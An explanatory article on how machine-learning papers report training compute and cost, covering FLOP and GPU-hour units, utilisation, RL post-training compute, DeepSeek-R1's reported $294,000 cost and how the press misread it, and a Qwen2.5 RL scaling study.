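# Reporting training compute and cost in machine-learning papers: GPU-hours, FLOP and why the figures are hard to compare

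## The units of training compute and how a reinforcement-learning run uses them

Training compute is the amount of arithmetic that computers carry out to train a machine-learning model. A language model consists of billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and training repeatedly adjusts them to improve the model's output. Each adjustment requires multiplications and additions, and the total for a large model now exceeds 10^24 operations. Researchers publish this total, or a related figure, so that readers can see roughly what a result cost and whether a new method is better or only had more funding. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) gathered estimates for 123 milestone systems and found that training compute had doubled about every six months since the early 2010s. The European Union and California now attach legal duties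 to models whose training took more than a set number of operations.

Most large language models are trained in stages. In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a huge body of text, which produces a base model. Reinforcement-learning (RL) post-training then has the base model attempt tasks, such as mathematics problems or software repairs, and reinforces the attempts that score well. Papers on RL post-training report what a run used in dollars, hours of chip time, training steps, samples or arithmetic operations. Converting between these units depends on details of the chips, the model and the schedule, which a paper may not give.

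### Operations, speeds and hours

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on floating-point numbers, the format in which computers store numbers with a fractional part. FLOP/s measures speed in operations per second. The literature often confuses the two, partly because many authors write "FLOPs" for the count and "FLOPS" for the speed. Desislavov, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo (2021), in *Compute and Energy Consumption Trends in Deep Learning Inference*, complained that even the word "compute" can mean either.

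The count has its own soft spots. Chips usually do a multiplication and an addition together, as one instruction. Most authors count that as two operations, and so do chip makers when they advertise speeds, but some measuring software counts it as one. This alone can put a factor of two between two honest reports, as Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* warns. (Jaime Sevilla and co-authors wrote that guide in 2022, and much later practice follows it.)

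A GPU-hour is one AI chip reserved for one hour, whether or not the chip is busy. Eight chips reserved for sixteen hours make 128 GPU-hours. The unit is popular because it is easy to log and closely tracks the rental bill, but a new chip does far more arithmetic in an hour than an old one, and the software also affects how much gets done. *Compute-Efficient Deep Learning* (Bartoldson, Kailkhura and Blalock, 2022) calls comparisons of training time across papers "dubious at best". It also criticizes operation counts, which have no formal universal definition and leave out the time that chips spend fetching data from memory or exchanging it with each other.

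Converting GPU-hours to operations requires the chip's speed. A chip's peak throughput is the highest FLOP/s its maker says it can reach at a given numerical precision, which is the number of bits used to represent each number. BF16 uses 16 bits and FP8 uses 8, and fewer bits usually allow more operations per second. Nvidia's widely used H100 has a BF16 peak of 989 TFLOP/s, or 989 trillion operations per second.

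The peak speeds on Nvidia's data sheets often assume "sparse" arithmetic, in which the chip skips a share of the multiplications, and ordinary training cannot count on that. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) points out that Nvidia quotes 360 PFLOP/s (a PFLOP is 10^15 operations) for a rack of 72 GB200 chips and adds that the dense figure, with no skipping, is half as large. The dense peak is therefore 2.5 PFLOP/s per chip, and using the headline number instead doubles the estimate.

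No run reaches peak throughput, because data has to arrive from memory, chips have to wait for one another, and some of the work on the chip is bookkeeping. Utilisation, usually called model FLOPs utilisation (MFU), is the share of peak throughput that a run spends on the model's own arithmetic. Hardware FLOPs utilisation counts everything the chip executes. The two differ largely because of recomputation, in which the chip discards intermediate results to save memory and calculates them again later. According to the guide *FLOP, FLOPs, FLOPS, IsoFLOP*, full recomputation adds about a third to the arithmetic, which MFU does not count.

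Low-precision training makes utilisation even harder to interpret. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* runs part of its training with 4-bit numbers but calculates utilisation by dividing the achieved throughput by the BF16 peak. The result is a fair measure of effective speed, but it does not show how busy the 4-bit circuits were, and in principle it could exceed 100%.

### Two ways to estimate the total

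Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez of OpenAI introduced the two standard estimates in 2018, by Sevilla and colleagues' account. The hardware method starts from the machines:

C = N × L × H × U

Training compute in FLOP is C = N × L × H × U, where N is the number of chips, L the length of the run in seconds, H the peak throughput of one chip in FLOP/s and U the utilisation. A single H100 running for one hour at its peak of 989 × 10^12 FLOP/s would perform 3.6 × 10^18 FLOP. At 40% utilisation it performs about 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP, and at 10% about 3.6 × 10^17, though both are billed as one GPU-hour.

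So the method is only as accurate as the value used for U, which outsiders rarely know. Epoch AI proposed defaults of 0.3 for large language models and 0.4 for other networks. These were reasonable in 2022, when published figures for large runs ranged from 25% for GPT-3 to 56.5% for Google's LaMDA, but they are still guesses. Sometimes the precision has to be guessed too. OpenAI reported that its Image GPT model had taken roughly 2,500 days of V100 chip time but did not state the precision. Epoch AI inferred 16-bit arithmetic from the model's size and date, took 30% of the corresponding peak, and arrived at 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP.

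The architecture method ignores the machines and counts what the mathematics requires:

C = 6 × P × D

Training takes about 6PD FLOP, where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. (Many papers write N for the parameters, so the formula often appears as 6ND.) The rule goes back to *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), and *CWM* (2025), a report on a code model from Meta, derives the 6. In the forward pass, which turns the input into a prediction, the chip multiplies each parameter by an incoming number and adds the product to a running sum. That makes 2 operations per parameter for each token. The backward pass, which works out how to reduce the error, calculates two results for each parameter: how the error depends on the parameter itself, so that training can adjust it, and how the error depends on the incoming number, so that the calculation can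 continue into the layer before. Each result takes another multiplication and addition, which adds 4 operations and brings the total to 6. A model with 70 billion parameters and 2 trillion training tokens therefore takes about 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP to train.

The 6 is an approximation that leaves out most of the arithmetic of attention, the component that relates each token to the others in the text. This arithmetic grows with the length of the text. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* counts 57.9 billion FLOP per token for its model on texts of 8,192 tokens, and by its formula attention accounts for 22% of that. *CWM*'s convention, which is also valid, counts only half as much attention because each token needs to be related only to the tokens before it. It would give about 51.5 billion FLOP per token for the same model.

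A mixture-of-experts model processes each token with only some of its parameters, so P has to be the number of these active parameters. The Beam model, which Reflection AI released in November 2026, has 501.3 billion parameters in total and 23.4 billion active ones. Using the total in the formula would overestimate its compute 21-fold.

Beam is a convenient test of both methods because Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) publishes nearly every input. Pre-training covered 23.8 trillion tokens and used 6,144 Nvidia GB300 chips for 21.9 days, or 3.2 million GPU-hours. The report takes each chip's peak as 2,250 TFLOP/s and gives an average utilisation of 18%. It also reports that 77% of the elapsed time went into training steps that contributed to the final model, a share it calls "goodput". Most of the rest went to crashes, restarts, repeated work and 1.7 days when the cluster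 was used for something else.

| Estimate of Beam's pre-training compute | FLOP |
|---|---|
| Architecture method, 6 × 23.4 billion × 23.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| Hardware method, reported utilisation (18%) and goodput (77%) | 3.6 × 10^24 |
| Hardware method, default utilisation of 30% | 7.8 × 10^24 |
| Hardware method, assumed utilisation of 40% | 1.0 × 10^25 |

The first two rows agree to within a tenth, which is less impressive than it looks. Reflection AI calculated the 18% by taking 6 operations per active parameter per token and dividing by the peak, so the hardware method is mostly handing back the number that went into it. The lower rows are what an outsider would get who knew the chips and the dates but not the utilisation. The last is three times too high, and it lands just above the EU's 10^25 threshold. When the authors of the Epoch AI guide ran both methods on a handful of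 older models, the answers differed by at most a factor of 1.7. They recommended counting operations wherever possible, since utilisation is hard to estimate. (The EU has its own version of both formulas.)

### One step of reinforcement learning

Pre-training is fairly uniform because the text already exists and every chip spends its time on forward and backward passes. RL post-training has to produce its own training material first. *ThunderSync* (Kang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes a small run that trained a 27-billion-parameter model on software repair, using one machine with eight Nvidia B200 chips. Four chips generated attempts while the other four did the training.

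1. The system draws a batch of prompts, here 32 of them.
2. The generating chips produce several rollouts for each prompt. A rollout is one complete attempt at the task, and this run made eight per prompt, 256 altogether. An attempt can last up to 300 turns, in each of which the model writes something, a sandboxed computer may execute it, and the output goes back to the model.
3. Each finished rollout receives a score, the reward. With code this typically means running tests. Other tasks need a second model as judge.
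4. The training chips compute the loss, a single number that expresses what the update should make more or less likely. In the common method GRPO, a rollout's weight in the loss is its reward minus the average of its group, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight attempts succeed, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, the successes get a weight of about +1.7 and the failures about −0.6.
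5. A backward pass turns the loss into an adjustment for every parameter, and the optimiser applies it.
6. The system copies the new parameters to the generating chips, which start on the next batch.

Patel and AJ (2025), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning*, note that the number of rollouts per prompt varies from a few to hundreds. This number largely determines how much generation a run needs. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?*, found that the number of prompts multiplied by the number of rollouts per prompt is the quantity that matters for learning. Runs with 128 prompts and 8 rollouts each learned about as fast, per rollout, as runs with 64 prompts and 16 rollouts each. Readers can therefore tell little about how much work a run did from its number of steps unless the paper also reports both numbers.

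Some rollouts use compute without contributing to training. If all eight attempts succeed, or all fail, every weight in step 4 is zero and the group drops out of the update, even though the chips have already generated it. Chen, Cheang and Patel (2026), in *RL Systems Mind the Gap*, ran several such trainings for the research firm SemiAnalysis. In one, an average of 55% of the problems were so easy that every attempt passed. In another, the system launched more rollouts than it needed, to avoid waiting for slow ones, and discarded 60% of them. This makes the D in 6 × P × D ambiguous, because it could count all the tokens generated or only those trained on. The 6 can change too. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), for example, uses 8, or 10 when the method also uses a frozen reference model.

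Scheduling affects GPU-hours as much as any of this. In the small software-repair run, generating and scoring a batch took 650 seconds and learning from it took another 646. If the two phases take turns, the training chips sit idle for 49.5% of each step, and the generating chips sit idle while the others learn. Kang and colleagues rearranged the work so that learning on a finished rollout could begin while other rollouts were still going, and proved that the updates are mathematically the same. Utilisation of the training chips rose from 24.0% to 45.9%. The model reached a given score on a standard test of software repair after 121 GPU-hours instead of 234, although the operation counts for the two runs would have been almost the same.

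### Why generation leaves chips underused

The model generates one token at a time because each token depends on the one before. For each token, the chip has to read every active parameter from memory, but it does only 2 operations per parameter. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) works through the example of a 70-billion-parameter model on Nvidia's older A100 chip (the model would not fit on one, but the ratios hold). The chip reads 140 gigabytes of parameters and performs 140 billion operations per token, or one operation per byte. It could perform 156 operations in the time it takes to read a byte, so utilisation is about 0.6%, and the arithmetic circuits are idle the rest of the time while the chip reads from memory.

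The remedy is to generate many rollouts in parallel, so that the chip reads the parameters once for all of them. With 64 at once, the same calculation gives a limit of around 40%, before other overheads. Pre-training doesn't have this problem in the same form, because the whole text is available from the start and the chip can process thousands of positions together. Li and colleagues measured this difference between generation and training on fixed hardware. In one set of runs, a batch four times as large took only 1.74 times as long to generate, which means the chips had had plenty of unused capacity. In another set, doubling the batch roughly doubled the time for the parameter update, from 101 to 209 seconds, as expected when the chips are already busy.

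Large batches help less as their shorter rollouts finish. Rollouts vary greatly in length, so towards the end of a batch the whole system waits for a few long ones. In traces from a run on 16 chips, *BatchGen* (2026) attributes 30% to 80% of generation time to these last rollouts, with an average of no more than half a rollout in progress per chip. *JigsawRL* (2026) reports that tool use also affects utilisation, which jumps when a new turn brings in text for the model to read, falls while the model writes, and drops off when a rollout is waiting for an external program to finish. These effects matter because generation takes up most of the training time. *BatchGen* puts its share at 60% to 80%, and work cited by Kang and colleagues goes as high as 90%.

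One utilisation figure therefore cannot describe a whole RL run, and the published figures mostly describe the training chips. The way utilisation is calculated also differs between phases. *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026), a benchmark for AI infrastructure, counts about 2 operations per parameter for each token generated and 6 for each token trained on. In the SemiAnalysis run that discarded 60% of its rollouts, 64 chips trained the model and 192 generated rollouts. Chen and colleagues report 10.5% utilisation for the training chips but no figure for the generating chips.

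Their numbers allow a rough estimate. Over time the two groups of chips handle the same rollouts, but generation needs a third of the arithmetic per token and had three times as many chips, so each generating chip did about a ninth as much useful work as a training chip. That is a little over 1% of the BF16 peak, or perhaps 3% if the discarded rollouts are counted as though they had all run to full length. Utilisation across all 256 chips was therefore roughly 3% to 5%, and an estimate that assumed 40% would be too high by a factor of about ten. The generating chips also worked in FP8 while the training chips used BF16, so there is no single peak to put into the formula.

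The same uncertainty appears at a far larger scale in Beam. Its main RL campaign ran for about four weeks on some 10,500 chips, with between 3.9 and 5.4 generating chips for every training chip. If all the chips were reserved throughout, the campaign used about 7 million GPU-hours, more than twice as many as pre-training. RL did not necessarily take more arithmetic, however. In Reflection AI's table, utilisation falls from 18% in pre-training to 7.7% in the last part of midtraining, an intermediate stage with very long texts, and there is no entry for RL. The campaign would come to 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP at 18% utilisation and 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP at 3%. The lower figure seems closer to the truth because around four-fifths of the chips were generating, but a well-run system of that size could achieve well over 3%.

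### What a reported figure covers

Even when papers specify the unit and the utilisation, they differ in which computations they include in the figure, using one of three scopes.

The narrowest compute count covers only the final run, which produced the published model. Most RL papers refer to this run when they give a number, but it can be unclear what belongs to it. For example, Beam's training used a separate judge model on some tasks, running on its own chips, and a count restricted to "the model's own" operations would leave out the judge.

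A wider scope includes all the runs of the project, including failures, pilot runs and searches for good settings. Li and colleagues trained the same model on the same hardware with seven batch sizes and one control. Their fastest configuration took 8.4 hours to reach the target score, and all eight together took 97.8. The comparison was the purpose of that paper, but a team that ran such a sweep privately and reported only the fastest run would be reporting about a twelfth of the hours it used. The wider scope also includes data preparation. One RL stage of Alibaba's Qwen 3 used fewer than 4,000 question-and-answer pairs, but Patel and AJ argue that finding questions of the right difficulty took extensive filtering and repeated runs of the model. The sample count doesn't include that work.

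The third scope covers the whole chain behind the finished model, from pre-training of the base model through any intermediate stages to post-training. The 121 GPU-hours of the software-repair run include all of the RL but exclude the far larger effort that Alibaba's Qwen team had put into training the model it started from. Epoch AI recommended counting pre-training towards the total and leaving out exploratory runs, partly because the training of the final version is what matters for reproducing a system and partly because hardly anyone reports them. For Beam, the chain consists of 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP of pre-training, a comparatively short midtraining and the RL campaign. Pre-training and RL together come to about 5 × 10^24 FLOP under one of the two utilisation figures for the RL and nearly 1.4 × 10^25 under the other.

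## Reporting in dollars: DeepSeek-R1's 294,000-dollar training cost

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025. The model performed about as well as OpenAI's o1, and technology shares fell sharply because investors thought DeepSeek had built it for very little money. The paper released with the model did not give a training cost. In September 2025, Guo, Yang and colleagues published a peer-reviewed version in *Nature*, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), with a supplement that put the cost at $294,000.

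The 294,000 dollars covers two models and a dataset. DeepSeek trained the first model, R1-Zero, by applying RL directly to DeepSeek-V3-Base, a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active. R1-Zero reasoned well, but its answers were hard to read and sometimes switched between Chinese and English. For R1, DeepSeek therefore started again from the same base model, trained it to imitate a few thousand readable examples, a method called supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and then applied RL. DeepSeek then collected about 800,000 more examples, partly from that model's output, fine-tuned the base model on them and applied RL again.

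### How the figure adds up

The supplement gives the number of chips, the approximate hours and an assumed rental price of $2 per hour for each Nvidia H800, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market. The total is the product of these three figures.

| Item | Chips × hours | GPU-hours as reported | Cost at $2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 512 × 198 = 101,376 | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating the SFT data | not given | 5,000 | $10,000 |
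| R1 | 512 × 80 = 40,960 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | | 147,000 | $294,000 |

The arithmetic works, apart from a small discrepancy in R1's training time. DeepSeek gives this as "about 4 days, or roughly 80 hours", but four days are 96 hours. Using 96 would add about 8,000 GPU-hours and $16,000, so DeepSeek evidently used 80 to calculate the total. It doesn't say how the 80 hours were divided between the two rounds of RL, or whether they include the fine-tuning in between.

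The number of chips appears in the supplement as "64*8", meaning 64 machines with eight chips each, or 512 chips. The updated preprint, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), prints it the same way. Some software treats asterisks as formatting and removes them, which turns "64*8" into "648". That number cannot be right, because 648 chips running for 198 hours and then 80 hours, plus the data creation, would come to about 185,000 GPU-hours and $370,000, not the reported $294,000.

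### How the figure changed in retelling

A Reuters report published by CTV News gave the $294,000 cost and the 512 chips, and said R1 had trained on them for "a total of 80 hours". It left out R1-Zero's 198 hours, which account for more than two-thirds of the cost. At DeepSeek's price of $2 per GPU-hour, 512 chips for 80 hours cost $82,000. Dividing the full $294,000 by those GPU-hours gives a price of $7.18, over three and a half times the one DeepSeek used. TechSpot's *In rare disclosure, DeepSeek claims R1 model training cost just $294K* also pairs the 80 hours with the full cost.

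The press's cost comparisons were further off than the GPU-hours. Reuters compared the $294,000 with a remark by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that "foundational model training" had cost his company much more than $100 million. Altman was talking about building a base model, which DeepSeek's figure excludes. ITPro's *DeepSeek's R1 model training costs pour cold water* compared the figure with a projection by Anthropic's Dario Amodei that a new model could one day cost $100 billion. Gizmodo's *We Finally Know How Much It Cost to Train China's Astonishing DeepSeek* presented $294,000 and 512 chips simply as what it took to train the model.

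Some news coverage did mention that the figure excluded the base model. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, a reprint of *Nature*'s own news story, gave the cost as "the equivalent of" $294,000, on top of roughly $6 million for the base model. The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000* also noted the exclusion.

The training figures for R1's base model, DeepSeek-V3, have also been misreported. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the total as "2.788M" GPU-hours in the text and "2788K" in a table, which are easy to combine by mistake into 2,788M. That is a thousand times too many, and would take about 155 years on DeepSeek's cluster of 2,048 chips. *DeepResearchEval* (2026), a study of automated fact-checking, includes a statement with this error, which a human annotator had marked as correct. The AI fact-checker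 caught the error but wrongly added that the $5.6 million cost was a community estimate and not in DeepSeek's paper. The cost is in the same table as the GPU-hours.

### What the sum leaves out

The largest omission is the base model. Its reported costs, again at $2 an hour, are:

| Stage of DeepSeek-V3 | H800 hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
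| Extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

R1 started from the base model, before V3's own post-training, so the training that produced it consists of the first two rows and the 147,000 GPU-hours for R1. Together these total 2.93 million GPU-hours, or $5.86 million, twenty times the headline figure. The two models' costs cannot be fully separated, because V3's post-training drew on reasoning skills from a model of the R1 series, and R1's fine-tuning reused data from V3's post-training.

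The cost table has no separate entry for much of the R1 project. DeepSeek prepared for the run with a 30-billion-parameter model on older A100 chips, and the supplement gives neither hours nor dollars for that work. The supplement also describes RL on a separate 32-billion-parameter model, experiments with a reward for sticking to one language, and six smaller models that DeepSeek fine-tuned on R1's data. DeepSeek also trained two models to score answers for helpfulness and safety, using 66,000 pairs of answers and 106,000 labelled prompts. The 41,000 hours listed for R1 may include some of this work, but the table has only three items and doesn't show whether they do.

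V3's table has similar limits. DeepSeek disclosed that it excludes earlier research and experiments on "architectures, algorithms, or data". Not all of these experiments were small. According to *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), a later DeepSeek paper about hardware, the team tested 8-bit training on models of 16 billion and 230 billion parameters before using it for V3. *How DeepSeek Did It* cites sceptical observers who said the $5.6 million also left out salaries, buying and labelling data, failed runs and other research.

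The best-known estimate of the wider cost is SemiAnalysis's *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), which called the $6 million figure "wrong" as a cost of the model. It put DeepSeek's hardware spending at well over $500 million across the company's history, and estimated that all its servers cost about $1.6 billion in capital and $944 million to operate. However, those sums cover some 50,000 chips that DeepSeek shares with High-Flyer and that are also used for trading, research and serving users. No one has shown how much of the cost is due to V3 or R1.

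Epoch AI, writing at about the same time, found no sign that DeepSeek had understated V3's training cost. A run of that size on those chips should take roughly the hours reported, and if anything the reported hours looked high. The two analyses are compatible, since Epoch AI was checking the cost of one run and SemiAnalysis was objecting to treating that as the cost of a model. SemiAnalysis also suggested that DeepSeek had not disclosed R1's compute because doing so would reveal that it had more chips than people assumed. The 512 chips DeepSeek disclosed for R1 eight months later were a quarter of the cluster that trained V3.

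Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared three developers' spending on R&D computing with the estimated cost of the final runs behind their released models. The final runs made up 9.6% of that spending at OpenAI, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. If DeepSeek's share was similar, final runs worth $5.86 million would imply $26 million to $61 million of R&D computing, excluding salaries. This is only a rough guide, because the shares cover a year's spending across all of a company's models, and DeepSeek has not published equivalent figures.

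### What an hour of chip time costs

DeepSeek's assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour was reasonable. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, lists the RL stage of the Chinese model MiniMax-M1 at 258,048 H800 hours and $0.53 million, or just over $2 an hour. But the reported cost rises or falls in proportion to the assumed price, and Denain and Wu use a range of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour for Chinese developers.

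| Price per GPU-hour | R1 (147,000 hours) | V3 (2,788,000 hours) |
|---|---|---|
| $1.50 | $221,000 | $4.2 million |
| $2.00 | $294,000 | $5.6 million |
| $3.00 | $441,000 | $8.4 million |

The chips, hours and operations are the same in every row, but the cost doubles from top to bottom. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) shows a similar effect in its use of general formulas to predict V3's GPU-hours and cost. The predicted 2.5 million GPU-hours came within about a tenth of the reported 2.8 million. The predicted cost of $2.9 million was only about half of the reported $5.6 million, mostly because the formulas implied a lower price per GPU-hour, about $1.16.

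DeepSeek also probably didn't pay anyone $294,000, although Reuters reported that the company had "spent" it. According to SemiAnalysis, DeepSeek mostly runs its own data centres. An owner spends most of the money before a run begins, and the additional spending for the run is mainly on electricity. The run's cost should also include a fair share of the purchase price, but that share depends on how much the chips are used over their lifetime. Spread over 50,000 chips and an assumed life of four years, SemiAnalysis's two totals come to about $1.45 per chip per hour, including idle hours. If the chips are idle half the time, each hour of use costs $2.90.

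A rental price is still a sensible convention for comparing runs. It counts owned and rented hardware the same way, and it roughly shows what another team would have to pay to repeat the work. A paper that uses it should give the GPU-hours and the hourly price separately, as DeepSeek did, so that readers can substitute their own price.

### Did R1-Zero's RL take 3.75% of pre-training compute?

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, wrote that R1-Zero used 100,000 H800 hours for RL, "3.75% of its pre-training compute". The percentage is 100,000 divided by V3's 2,664,000 hours of pre-training. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, arrives at about 5% by taking all 147,000 hours for R1 as a share of the total including V3. Both are correct as shares of GPU-hours. As shares of operations they hold only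 if the chips were equally productive in both phases:

share of operations = share of GPU-hours × (utilisation in RL ÷ utilisation in pre-training)

For V3's pre-training, the architecture method gives 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* counts about 250 billion operations per token, which raises the total to 3.7 × 10^24. Over the reported GPU-hours, the lower total implies 35% utilisation of the H800's BF16 peak. V3 trained largely in FP8, which has twice the peak, so utilisation relative to the FP8 peak was about 17%. Epoch AI's figure was 23%, because it assumed a slower version of the card than the one DeepSeek later described. The BF16 peak is adequate for comparing the two phases, as long as both are measured against it.

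DeepSeek gave no operation count for the RL, but Guo and colleagues published enough to estimate one. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 rollouts per question, for a total of 5.3 million rollouts. Epoch AI had estimated an average rollout length of about 4,000 tokens from a chart in the January version of the paper. It assumed 8 operations per active parameter for each token, because V3's form of attention makes generation require unusually many operations. These values give 6.3 × 10^21 FLOP for the RL, which is 0.2% of the pre-training compute and implies utilisation of a little under 2%.

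The average rollout length is the least certain part of this estimate. Guo and colleagues raised the limit from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens after step 8,200, and responses then became much longer. A generous estimate would assume an average of 10,000 tokens over the whole run and twice as much arithmetic per token, because attention takes more computation as responses lengthen. The average would be that high only if rollouts in the last 2,200 steps were about 32,000 tokens long. Under these assumptions, the total would be 3.2 × 10^22 FLOP, which is 1% of pre-training compute and implies a utilisation of 9%.

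So the true share of operations was probably between 0.2% and 1%. Even with the doubled arithmetic, rollouts would have had to average nearly 40,000 tokens to reach 3.75%, about the average if every one had run to its limit. R1's RL was small next to pre-training by either figure, and both are far below the one-third share that matters under the EU's rules for modified models. But the discrepancy matters a good deal for anyone who uses 3.75% as a baseline for the growth of RL compute, or who compares R1-Zero with the 100,000-hour run in Khatri and colleagues' own study, which used newer chips and a far smaller model.

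Dollar figures have the same problem. At $2 per GPU-hour, a dollar spent on V3's pre-training bought about 6 × 10^17 operations, while a dollar spent on R1-Zero's RL bought between a twentieth and a quarter as many.

Epoch AI's estimate from before the disclosure shows how a plausible dollar figure can mislead. DeepSeek had not yet published its batch size, so Epoch AI used one from DeepSeek's earlier work, 1,024 questions with 64 rollouts each, and flagged it as the biggest uncertainty. The real batch was 128 times smaller. Epoch AI's operation count for R1-Zero, 6.1 × 10^23 FLOP, was therefore too high by a factor of roughly 20 to 100. Yet its cost estimate of about $1 million was only five times the $202,000 that DeepSeek later reported. Epoch AI had also overestimated utilisation, assuming that RL would use the chips about as well as pre-training did and dismissing a figure of around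 5% as unrealistic. That lowered the cost estimate and offset much of the error in the operation count. By March 2026 Denain and Wu, also at Epoch AI, were assuming much lower utilisation for RL, 5% to 20% in their main text and 1% to 10% in their appendix. R1-Zero fits the appendix's range better.

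## Counting operations: the Qwen2.5 scaling study

DeepSeek published the hours and hourly price of its RL runs but no operation count. Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, measured compute in operations, which let them compare models of very different sizes on one axis. They applied a single RL recipe to Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, which share an architecture and come in seven sizes from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and asked how much each model improved for the compute used.

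### Design and results

The training data were about 50,000 mathematics problems, sorted from easy to hard. The team trained with GRPO, and a script gave each rollout a reward of 1 if its final answer was correct and 0 otherwise. They used both the base models and the "instruct" versions, which Alibaba had tuned to follow instructions, and repeated each configuration three times. They measured performance by what they call test loss, the share of 500 held-out problems that a model gets wrong.

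Test loss fell with compute along a roughly straight line on logarithmic axes:

log L = −k(N) × log C + E(N)

Here L is the test loss, C the training compute, N the number of parameters, and E(N) sets the height of the line. The slope k(N) is the learning efficiency. For the base model with 14 billion parameters, the fitted slope was 0.068, so ten times as much compute reduces the share of wrong answers by about 14%. For the 7-billion model it was 0.037, a reduction of about 8%. The slope rises with model size but levels off beyond 32 billion parameters. Tan and colleagues describe this with k(N) = Kmax / (1 + N0/N), where Kmax is a ceiling and N0 is the model size at which k(N) is half of Kmax. A curve fitted to the models up to 32 billion parameters closely predicted the slope of the 72-billion model.

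The choice of unit affects one of the main results. After training on the same number of problems, a larger model always had the lower test loss. But at the same number of operations, the 32-billion-parameter model at first had a lower loss than the 72-billion-parameter model, because each of its steps used less than half as many operations and so it had completed more steps.

### What the study counts as compute

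The study's appendix defines the compute of one training step as 6 × N × T, where N is the number of non-embedding parameters and T is the number of tokens processed in the step. A run's total is the sum over its steps. This formula counts only the update and omits the compute for generating the rollouts and running the reference model, a frozen copy of the starting model. GRPO, as used here, includes a small penalty for drifting away from that copy, so the copy has to score every rollout too.

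Leaving out generation affects the study's own conclusions less than one might expect. The appendix shows that if true compute is a constant multiple of N times the amount of data, changing the constant changes E(N) but not the slope, so adding generation would shift every curve to the right by the same distance. But comparing a total from these plots with one from another paper could mean comparing two different quantities.

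The multiple also varies somewhat across the seven models. Alibaba's non-embedding figures exclude both the embedding, a table that turns each token into a list of numbers, and the output matrix, which is the same size and scores every possible next token. Leaving out the embedding is sensible because it needs almost no arithmetic, but the output matrix requires a full multiplication. In the smallest Qwen2.5 model, the output matrix has 136 million parameters beside 358 million others, so a count based on Alibaba's figures leaves out more than a quarter of the arithmetic. In the largest model, it leaves out less than 2%.

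Counts that cover only parameter updates are common, probably in part because of the training software. The veRL framework, which Tan and colleagues used, logs utilisation only for these updates. *Planner-R1* (2025), which trained Qwen3 models to plan trips, calculated its operation count by multiplying the logged utilisation by peak throughput, the number of chips and the time spent on updates. It states that the count excludes generation and the reference model, because veRL reports nothing for them.

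*BREAD* (2025) reaches the same total by a different method. It counts eight rollouts of D tokens as eight forward and eight backward passes, or 6 × 8 × ND, as though generating a rollout could also serve as the forward pass of the update. Ordinarily it can't, because generation software discards the intermediate results that the backward pass needs. The training software therefore has to run the rollout through the model again.

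### The operation count for an RL run

Counting operations for a dense model, which uses all N of its parameters for every token, takes the same arithmetic as in pre-training. Generating T tokens takes one forward pass per token, or 2NT operations. Training on them once takes another 6NT, so the basic total is 8NT.

Each extra scoring pass adds 2NT, so a reference model of the same size brings the total to 10NT. GRPO compares the model's old and new token probabilities, and the generation software computes slightly different values from the training software, so many systems also recalculate the old probabilities in the training software. *Staying in the Sweet Spot* (2025) lists all four phases (generation, old probabilities, reference probabilities and update), which together come to 12NT if prompts are short.

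Two further quantities vary a great deal between runs. Some rollouts never reach the update, and some runs train on the same rollouts several times. With s for the number of scoring passes, d for the share of generated tokens that the run discards and e for the number of times it trains on each remaining token, the count becomes:

C = NT × (2 + 2s + 6e(1 − d))

This assumes that scoring happens before the discarding. If it happens afterwards, the 2s also shrinks by the factor (1 − d).

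| Run | Operations |
|---|---|
| Generate, then train once | 8NT |
| The same with a reference model | 10NT |
| The same with a reference model and recalculated old probabilities | 12NT |
| No scoring passes, 60% of tokens discarded | 4.4NT |
| No scoring passes, nothing discarded, four updates on each token | 26NT |

Discarding reduces the number of operations per token generated but increases the number per token trained on. In the fourth row, only 0.4T tokens reach the update, so the run uses 11N operations for each of them. Multiplying the number of tokens in the updates by 8N would miss over a quarter of the total.

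Some of the discarded work can happen before RL begins. *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) starts from correct solutions that a model found by repeated sampling, and adds 2RND operations to its count for a problem that took R attempts of D tokens each. If a model solves a problem once in a hundred attempts, finding a solution takes 200ND operations on average, and training on it once takes 6ND.

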